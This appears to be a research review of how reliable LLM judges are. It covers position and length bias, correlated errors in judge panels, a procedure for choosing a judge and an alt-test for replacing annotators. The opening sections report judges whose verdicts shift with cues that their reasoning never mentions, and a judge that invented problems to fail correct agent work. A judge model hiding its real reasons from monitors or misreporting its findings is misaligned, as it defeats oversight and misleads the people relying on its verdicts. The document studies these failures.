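Gupta and colleagues claim that none of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning traces under the three notes mentioned the stakes, and they conclude that the bias is invisible to anyone who monitors a judge's reasoning. Even if the count is right, the conclusion needs evidence that the stakes changed R1's verdicts, because a judge that ignored the note would also have no reason to mention it.

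Surprisingly, a program that searched 4,560 traces for a list of words and phrases found none of them. The list included "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down", which are ordinary words in a discussion of harmful requests, and the program would have counted them whatever they referred to. If just one trace in a thousand contained any term on the list, the chance of finding none in 4,560 would be about 1%.

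One possible explanation is that the program missed the traces. Gupta and colleagues called R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, and their program looked for the marked block in which R1 writes its reasoning. OpenRouter returns reasoning in a field separate from the answer (OpenRouter, *Reasoning Tokens*), so a program that searched only the answer would have found nothing. When OpenRouter introduced this feature, users also had to request the reasoning explicitly (OpenRouter, *Reasoning Tokens for Thinking Models*, 2025). Some traces may also have been empty, since DeepSeek warns that R1 models sometimes skip their reasoning.

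Nothing in the paper shows that either problem occurred. But its appendix accounts for only 3,460 of the 4,560 R1 verdicts, even though Gupta and colleagues say their software read a verdict from every response. They also report no positive control, such as running the program on a few traces known to mention the stakes. Until someone runs such a control, the zero is weak evidence about what R1 discloses.

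Low rates of disclosure are plausible. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles that came with hints. The model acknowledged fewer than 2% of the helpful hints, but 94.6% of the harmful ones.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, studied the short written reasons that judges give with their verdicts. They added invented labels to pairs of answers, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", then swapped the labels to see whether the verdicts moved. Some of their results were:

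| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The date affected GPT-4o's and Qwen3's choices about equally, but only Qwen3 mentioned it in its reasons. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half its reasons, though that label barely affected its choices. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor measure of how much the label affects its choices.

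The prompt asked for these reasons after the verdict, so they could not have influenced it. A reasoning trace comes before the verdict and might reveal more.

Brown and colleagues give an example in which it did. An agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 were there. It still failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In another case, the judge confirmed that every file was in the right folder, then invented a problem with the folder's location. In a third, it gave a missing link as its reason for failing a piece of research, although it had accepted the same footnote as sufficient without the note.

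Three people read 97 of these overturned verdicts and sorted them by cause, using a majority vote. In 73%, the judge had found the right answer and then abandoned it. In 18%, it had investigated too little, and in 9%, it had made up evidence or a requirement. A search for the word "expert" would miss some of these cases, but a reader can often see that the verdict contradicts the judge's own findings. The three readers had an advantage over ordinary monitoring because they could compare each record with the same judge's work on the same task without the note.

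## How much do judge models differ, and does a good judge stay good on other tasks?

Judge models differ widely in how well they pick the correct answer, but much less in how well they match people's preferences. A judge that does well on one benchmark with verified answers usually does well on another, but agreement with human preferences doesn't reliably predict how well a judge picks correct answers. Position bias is even less consistent across datasets, and some judges that are barely affected by the order of the answers on one dataset are strongly affected on another. Combining several judges' votes helps less than one might expect, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

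### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Self-agreement | Position flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
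| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.947 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.077 | 0.057 |

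The last three columns come from MT-Bench. Self-agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha across three to five runs of the same prompt.

Across the 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench but only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench. A good judge has less room to stand out on MT-Bench because people often disagree about which answer they prefer.

Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. However, 5th place on MT-Bench is hard to distinguish from 17th, because the kappas of the judges from 5th to 17th are within 0.035 of each other, and with 2,391 comparisons, sampling error alone gives each kappa a margin of about ±0.03.

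In Norman and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, while the correlation between MT-Bench and either of them is only about 0.5. A judge that is good at finding the verified answer in one dataset therefore tends to be good at it in another. These data support a narrower conclusion than the study's claim that judge rankings don't transfer between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

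The study predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it can't show how those models compare.

### A steady judge can still be biased

Norman and colleagues use the term "consistency–bias paradox" for a judge that repeats its verdicts almost perfectly and also has a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the judges they reran (0.992) and the highest position bias of all 21 (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same combination to a lesser degree.

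Both are milder versions of a judge that always picks the same position, which is clearest from how often their verdicts flip when the answers are swapped. Qwen's individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt differed on about 1% of items at most. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items, so nearly all of those flips must come from the order. For Claude Opus 4.6, reruns differed on about 4% of MT-Bench items and swaps changed 3.8%, so its flips may just be variation between runs.

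The position-bias figures are less trustworthy than the flip rates. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but it does for nine of the 17 judges with both measurements. Ties may explain this. A judge that has no position preference but declares a tie on 20% of items would pick the first answer 40% of the time, so the formula |P(A wins) − 0.5| would give a bias of 0.1 instead of 0.

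The most important limit on these results is that the judges' reasoning was suppressed unevenly, so the study can't show whether reasoning lowers position bias.

Judges also differ in how consistent their verdicts are across repeated runs. On MT-Bench, the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict ranged from 0.5% to 5.7% across judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a larger spread in stability, about 40-fold, among the judges it tested.

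### Position bias on other tasks

Ten of the 17 judges had a position flip rate at least 1.5 times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly lower rates on JudgeBench, which might suggest that the best judges no longer have this problem.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) had judges predict which versions of chatbot responses containing advertising people would prefer. It tested three of the same models with the advertising labelled and unlabelled, and averaged flip rates over six criteria.

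| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Advertising, labelled | Advertising, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 11% | 21% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 2% | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 2% | 30% | 32% |

Two versions of one response are probably closer in quality than a correct and an incorrect answer, which would make the order matter more. Some of these flips may also be ordinary variation between reruns. Still, Opus's tiny position bias on MT-Bench was a poor predictor of its position bias on this task.

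Claude Haiku 4.5 is another example, with a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a dataset of summaries, and classified 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order of the summaries. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one.

A very high flip rate can itself reveal position bias. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, swapping the answers changes the winner with probability

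q² + (1 − q)²

A judge that chooses at random (q = 0.5) has a flip rate of 50%, and any preference for one position raises it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found flip rates of 42% for Qwen, 47% for Llama, 53% for Yi and 79% for Gemma. Gemma's rate is too high to be explained by random choices. Under this formula, it picked the first answer about 88% of the time, so a single verdict from it gives very little information about the answers. The rates for Qwen and Llama are below 50% and could come from noise, position bias or both.

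### Is length bias solved?

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they recommend no longer emphasizing length bias when validating judges.

That recommendation seems premature. Longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge would probably show some correlation between length and preference. Values this close to zero for every judge are surprising, and they may be an artefact of showing each pair in both orders. If the software reverses the length difference after the swap but still records the verdict under the original answer's label, the correlations from the two orders cancel out. It is unclear from the published description whether this happened.

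Padding an answer with text that adds nothing is a more direct test, because the quality stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* did this on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to trip up judges. The measured bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B to about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models, but it was still easy to detect.

### Replacing a judge

The same audit compares upgrading a judge to a larger model (from Qwen3 1.7B up to 32B) with upgrading it to a newer release (from MiniMax M2 up to M2.7). Each judge worked on four datasets, and the researchers tested every step in both series.

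Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B reliably improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, even the 32B model was no more accurate than the 1.7B one (77% versus 78%). None of the MiniMax updates made a reliable difference.

Newer releases weren't clearly less sensitive to order either. The position flip rate on LLMBar was 32% for Qwen3 1.7B and between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax releases, with the newest, M2.7, at the top of that range. The best judge also varied by dataset, with GLM-5.1 leading on LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes.

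Updating a judge model can change its results drastically without any obvious failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that scores proposals and keeps the top 30%. Switching from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 alone changed 59% of the selected proposals. Two random selections would differ by 70% on average, so the two versions agreed only slightly more than chance.

This happened because version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At least three-quarters of the selected set must therefore have come from this tied group, and the software's tie-breaking rule decided which of them to keep. Checking the distribution of scores would have shown the problem immediately.

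Other judge replacements matter much less. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each model as the judge. Switching the judge changed scores by an average of 4% of the full scale, and both judges rated the GPT-5.5 agent higher on average. A change of that size could still reverse a close ranking.

### RAND's harness

Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness to let developers run this kind of check on their own judge and rubric. It takes items with known labels, uses a language model to produce altered versions, and measures how often the judge gives the expected verdict. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting a safe response so that it breaks the rules, while paraphrasing, lengthening or reformatting the text should not. The harness can also edit the records of AI agents' work, and people can review the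 edits before the judge evaluates them.

They tried it on four judges and four benchmarks: graded student essays (PERSUADE), two sets of dangerous requests (HarmBench and FORTRESS) and harmful tasks for agents (AgentHarm). These are the average percentages of expected verdicts:

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
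| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

Dev and colleagues are clearly right that no judge was uniformly reliable. They also suggest that Llama, the cheapest of the four, tends to be the most reliable, but the evidence for this is weak because most tests used only ten items. A judge that passes seven of ten items could have a true pass rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

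The averages also mix reliability with accuracy. Even the repeatability test compares verdicts with the expected labels, so a judge that gave the same wrong grade every time would fail it.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same average across the two kinds of agent test, but opposite weaknesses. Claude recognised 94% of the records edited to meet the rubric but only 69% of those edited to violate it, while Gemini recognised 75% and 88% respectively. Someone screening for violations would therefore prefer Gemini.

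### Missing verdicts

Judges also differ in how often they return a usable verdict. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested whether chatbots refuse to help with scientific misconduct, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge all 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on 99.5% of them and Opus on 95.5%. The paper doesn't report how many of the failures were refusals by the judge and how many were unreadable.

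Opus returned a valid verdict on 97.2% of responses to openly improper requests, but on only 93.0% of responses to requests that disguised the misconduct most carefully. Dropping the cases without a valid verdict would therefore remove a larger share of the disguised requests, which chatbots are less likely to refuse.

Missing verdicts can also change which judge looks better. Three people labelled a sample of the responses. Opus agreed with their majority on 91.5% of the 973 cases it judged, and GPT-5.5 on 90.8% of all 997. If we count Opus's 24 missing verdicts as errors, its agreement falls to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's. More than half of those 24 were in the category where both judges agreed with people least often.

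Some evaluation programs hide missing scores by filling them in. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a judge rescored 1,498 items under a stricter prompt, but a content filter blocked three of them, and the program kept their old scores. Three items hardly matter, but if many were blocked, this rule would make the judge look more consistent than it was. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 as the judge on AgentHarm because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning. A program that only checks whether the score is readable would have accepted those verdicts.

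### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Two judges that agree may be making the same mistake. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Opus agreed with each other on 92.4% of responses to one group of disguised requests. On a sample of the same group, they agreed with the human majority on only 78% and 77% of responses, respectively. If those rates hold for the whole group, both judges disagreed with the human majority on about 19% of responses, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent.

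*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about legal analysis. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) rated how thoroughly each assessment covered the steps of the legal test. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the models but only 0.09 among the students. Each model's ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not valid.

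The students' low alpha weakens this conclusion. Nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5, so alpha gives them little credit for being within one point of each other 87% of the time. It also means that their average is a noisy standard. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of at most about √0.23, or 0.48, with such an average, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is much less weak than it first appears. On conciseness, the models agreed with each other no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). The study shows that agreement among judges can't replace a check against people, but it doesn't establish that these judges were wrong.

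### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Evaluators often take a majority vote among several different models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this works for nine judges from seven model families. The measure is the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are independent (φ = 0), and as one vote if they all make the same errors (φ = 1). Kohli found a φ of 0.391 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

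The panel did no better than its best member on most datasets. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires labels. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel would therefore still help someone who has no labels and must pick a judge at random, but it might not help someone with enough labels to identify the best judge.

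Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Human panels also provide fewer independent votes than they have members, because people find some of the same items difficult. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset, which is still about 1.5 to 2.4 times as many votes per person as per model.

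Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse. On MNLI, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

### Does it help to mix different models?

Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's tests. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge.

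More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the best single judge.

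Wrong benchmark labels could explain part of that correlation. Suppose each judge errs independently on 5% of items, and 3% of the labels are wrong. On most of the mislabelled items, every judge will give the right answer and be marked wrong, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation in their main panel, but those judges were small open-weight models with an accuracy of about 63%, and a few bad labels matter much less when judges make many errors of their own.

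Mixing strong and weak judges made their votes more independent but did not always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, which raised the effective number of independent votes to 3.8. On RewardBench, this mixed panel was less accurate than the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%). On a dataset of safety preferences, where the strong judges had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

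Shared errors also affect statistical tests. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, it is safer to count 100 observations than 1,000, because additional judges on the same question provide only partly new information. Hossain and colleagues simulated such comparisons. On one category of questions, they found a significant difference in 79% of cases when they counted every judgment as an observation, and in 52% when they counted each question once. On mathematics questions, the two methods almost always gave the same result.

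Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the error correlation between runs of the same Qwen3 judge was at least 0.94 on LLMBar, and using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The audit also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 reached the right verdict 89.7% of the time after debating, compared with 61.7% for Qwen alone and 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone, so using GLM-5.1 by itself would have worked just as well. The program also recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first response, and it didn't count how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain from debating may therefore come from later rounds replacing these default votes with readable verdicts.

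## How should a judge model and its settings be chosen?

The safest way to choose a judge is to try several complete configurations on a few hundred of the outputs it will have to judge, and to compare their verdicts with human labels. Public benchmarks can help narrow the field, but they can't settle the choice, because a judge's accuracy and position bias can differ greatly between tasks. The procedure has seven steps:

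1. Define the decision that depends on the verdicts, and what each kind of error costs.
2. Label a sample of outputs by hand.
3. Shortlist configurations, meaning combinations of model, endpoint, reasoning setting, prompt and output limit.
4. Measure each configuration's accuracy, self-agreement, position flips and wording sensitivity on the sample.
5. Choose by errors and cost.
6. Record every setting.
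7. Retest on fixed items after any change.

### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose a team uses a judge to screen 10,000 chatbot responses, of which 1% are bad. The judge flags 95% of the bad responses and 5% of the good ones. That gives 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about one in six flagged responses is bad.

The judge agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa is 0.26 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

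The harm done by 495 false flags depends on how the flags are used. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 16.5 hours. If the software blocks every flagged response, 495 users lose a good answer. If the team only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, false flags that fall equally on both do much less harm. Before testing any judge, it helps to write down roughly how many unnecessary reviews would be as bad as missing one bad response, such as 20.

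### Labelling a sample

A random sample of 200 responses from this example would contain about two bad ones, too few to measure what share of bad responses the judge catches. The team therefore needs to look for more, either in user complaints or among responses that at least one of several cheap judges flagged. People can also write bad responses on purpose. All of these sources are skewed, since users don't notice every problem, judges may all miss the same ones, and invented failures tend to be obvious. The team still needs a random part of the sample to measure how often the judge flags ordinary good responses.

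If a judge is tested on 29 bad responses and catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar bad responses. With fewer examples, the team can only make a weaker claim.

Several people should label at least some of the same items. If they often disagree, the criterion is probably unclear or a matter of taste, and switching to another judge model won't fix that.

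The team should also set aside part of the sample until it has made its choice. Suppose ten configurations are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors. On 100 items, the best will score about 90% on average just by luck. Testing the winner on the items set aside removes this advantage.

### Shortlisting configurations

A cheap model with a good prompt may do as well as an expensive one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) compared nine ways of reducing bias across five judge models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about $0.001 per verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at about $0.015. The gap is too small to show that Flash is the better judge, but it suggests that paying more gained little. The method mattered more than the model, raising agreement by up to 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash. Both models are old now, so a current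 shortlist should include newer ones. It should still have both a strong model and a cheap one, each tested with more than one prompt.

These are the main choices:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the team's own hardware | The team controls the version and can keep it | The team has to run the hardware and has fewer models to choose from |
| Commercial model with a pinned version | Access to the strongest models | The provider can retire it |
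| More reasoning | Helps when the judge has to check a calculation, code or evidence | Costs more, takes longer and adds little on easy items |
| Pass or fail instead of a score | Forces a clear decision and makes error rates easy to calculate | Hides small differences in quality |
| One criterion per call | Makes the judge less likely to overlook a violation | Needs more calls and may produce more false flags |

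The output limit is a simpler choice. It should be high enough that the judge almost never runs out of room before its verdict.

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends pass or fail labels over numerical scores because people and models tend to cluster scores in the middle or inflate them to be polite. This is good advice for screening, but less useful for ranking two good systems, because nearly all outputs from both may pass.

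*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) supports using one criterion per call. Judges in the study sometimes reported a violation when they checked one rule but missed it when the same rule was part of a longer list. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full rulebook. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

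False flags accumulate when a judge checks each criterion separately. If 21 checks each wrongly flag 1% of good responses, and their errors are independent, 19% of good responses will get at least one false flag. Each check therefore has to be much more precise than a single overall verdict would.

### Measuring each configuration

For pairwise verdicts, six calls per item are enough for the basic measurements: two with the original prompt, two with the answers swapped and two with the instruction reworded. Testing five configurations on 200 items would take 6,000 calls. A judge that sees one answer at a time needs only four calls per item because there is no order to swap. The identical calls give the rerun rate, the baseline for measuring the effects of answer order and wording.

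The team should switch off response caching during these tests, as Norman and colleagues did. Otherwise the software may return a stored answer to the second call, which would make the judge look perfectly consistent.

A judge model's preference for certain formatting is worth checking separately, and a few pairs with the same content in two formats would reveal it. In Soumik's tests, the preference for one style over another, mostly for formatted text over plain prose, was between 0.10 and 0.76, while position bias was never above 0.04.

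An accuracy of 85% measured on 200 items has a margin of error of about ±5 points. Comparing two configurations on the same items can detect smaller differences than that margin suggests, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose configuration A is right on 20 items that B gets wrong, and B is right on 8 that A gets wrong. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

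### When are repeated runs worth paying for?

Repeats help when a judge's errors vary from run to run. In the screening example, the team could run the judge up to three times on each response and combine the verdicts in different ways. If errors are independent between runs, the results are:

| Rule for flagging a response | True flags | False flags | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95 | 495 | 10,000 |
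| At least one flag in three runs | 100 | 1,412 | 28,345 |
| At least two flags in three runs | 99 | 72 | 20,950 |
| Three flags in three runs | 86 | 1 | 10,705 |

The number of calls assumes that the software stops as soon as the outcome is certain. If the rule requires three flags, one passing verdict decides the outcome, so most responses need only one call.

Compared with a single run, requiring three flags cuts the responses to review from 590 to 87 but misses about nine more bad ones. This is worthwhile only if missing one bad response is preferable to reviewing about 54 more responses. Requiring two flags catches more bad responses than a single run and raises far fewer false alarms, but needs about twice as many calls.

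All of this assumes that the judge's errors are independent across runs. If the judge flags the same good responses every time, all 495 false flags remain under every rule. Requiring three flags would then be worse than a single run, because it would remove only true flags. Real judges will usually fall between these two cases. For example, if the judge always flags 2% of the good responses and flags the others only occasionally, about 198 false flags will remain.

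The team can find out whether repeats will help by rerunning the judge on the items it wrongly flagged in the labelled sample. Repeats will help if most of the false flags disappear. If most come back, the money is better spent on the rubric, more reasoning or a different model.

### When is a second model worth paying for?

A second model can remove errors that the first one repeats, as long as it doesn't share them. It needs few extra calls if it only checks the first model's flags (590 in the example). If it also flags 40% of the 495 good responses that the first model flagged, 198 false flags remain.

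The labelled sample can show how many errors two models share, which their agreement alone can't show because models can agree on a wrong answer, as Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This is sensible, but two excellent judges will also be highly correlated because both are usually right, so correlated errors are a better reason to discount a judge than correlated verdicts.

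When missing a failure is worse than rejecting a good response, letting a minority of judges reject a response makes more sense than requiring a unanimous vote. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, tested such a "minority veto" but got a better result by using human labels. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a statistical correction calibrated on five labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model ensemble. A team with money for either more judges or more labels should therefore consider labels first.

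### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the false-flag problem on a large scale. Each of its judges looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a response that breaks off. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. The company had a second model re-examine every flagged failure, and that model confirmed only 6% of them.

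Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how the company fixed this for 21 deployed evaluators. They made three kinds of change:

- **Repeated runs.** Sixteen evaluators now run between three and five times, and a response fails only if every run fails it.
- **A model for each evaluator.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most questions of tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 handles checklist-like tasks such as finding mathematical errors.
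- **Softer rubrics.** Many evaluators now fail a response only if the problem is unambiguous or dominates the response. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three complimentary phrases close together, even when it also gave the student specific corrections.

They compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
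| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False flags fell by 99%. The exact figures are probably too favourable, because Rohlfs and colleagues chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the results, but the improvement is still large.

Repeated runs can't explain all of the difference, because the evaluator for reading level runs only once and still went from flagging 11% of cases to flagging none. The improvement in precision is also uneven. Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures came from two evaluators that look for truncated or malformed responses, which also run only once. The other 19 evaluators were right on 13 of their 58 flags, or 22%. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

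Confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43 even though most of the changes made the evaluators more reluctant to flag anything. Some evaluators got stricter instructions for particular failures, and new models may have found more. But the way of checking flags also changed. People reviewed all 88 later flags, while fixed rules dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones, possibly including real failures.

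The main uncertainty is how many failures the new evaluators miss. Rohlfs and colleagues tested this with 570 synthetic cases, each an egregious example of one failure, after dropping borderline cases. The new versions caught every failure, but a unanimous vote and a softer rubric are most likely to miss the borderline ones. The old versions had also done well, with at least half of them catching everything. Some evaluators had only 12 cases, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate of 74% on similar cases.

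Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because staff use the flags only to help decide how to improve the product. A separate system alerts teachers in real time when students enter worrying content. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimous rule would be wrong for that kind of front-line moderation.

### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

Sometimes a team wants to use a judge instead of paying people to label more data. There may be no correct answer to compare it with, and people disagree with each other, so a fixed target such as 80% agreement is hard to justify. The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, compares the judge with individual people instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set it out as follows:

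1. At least three people label the same items, and the judge labels them too.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, calculate how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the left-out person's label does. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person (ρ_judge), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
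4. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. If it is, the judge "wins" against that person.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the people. With three annotators, it has to win against two.

Suppose three people label a response good, good and bad, and the judge labels it good. If we leave out the person who chose bad, the judge matches both of the others and the person left out matches neither, so the judge does better. If we leave out one of the people who chose good, the judge and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie.

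Suppose that over 100 items the judge does better than one person on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Then ρ_judge is 0.85 and ρ_person is 0.90. The judge wins with ε = 0.2 (p ≈ 0.002) but not with ε = 0.1 (p ≈ 0.16). Winning therefore means only that the judge isn't worse than the person by more than ε, not that it is better.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that experts cost more, so replacing them saves more. But mistakes may also do more harm in fields that need experts, such as medicine, which would be a reason for a smaller ε. Calderon and colleagues allow other values if researchers justify them.

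The recommended sample is 50 to 100 items. With ε = 0.2, the best judge passed with fewer than 100 items in most of the datasets tested, while passing with ε = 0.1 typically took 100 to 150. Samples of fewer than 30 items require a different statistical test.

The alt-test has a serious weakness when one label is very common. In a dataset of summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency with the source, so a judge that always gave the top score would pass. In our screening example, a judge that never flagged anything would pass too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, but this works only if the sample contains enough of those items.

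### A version without shared annotators

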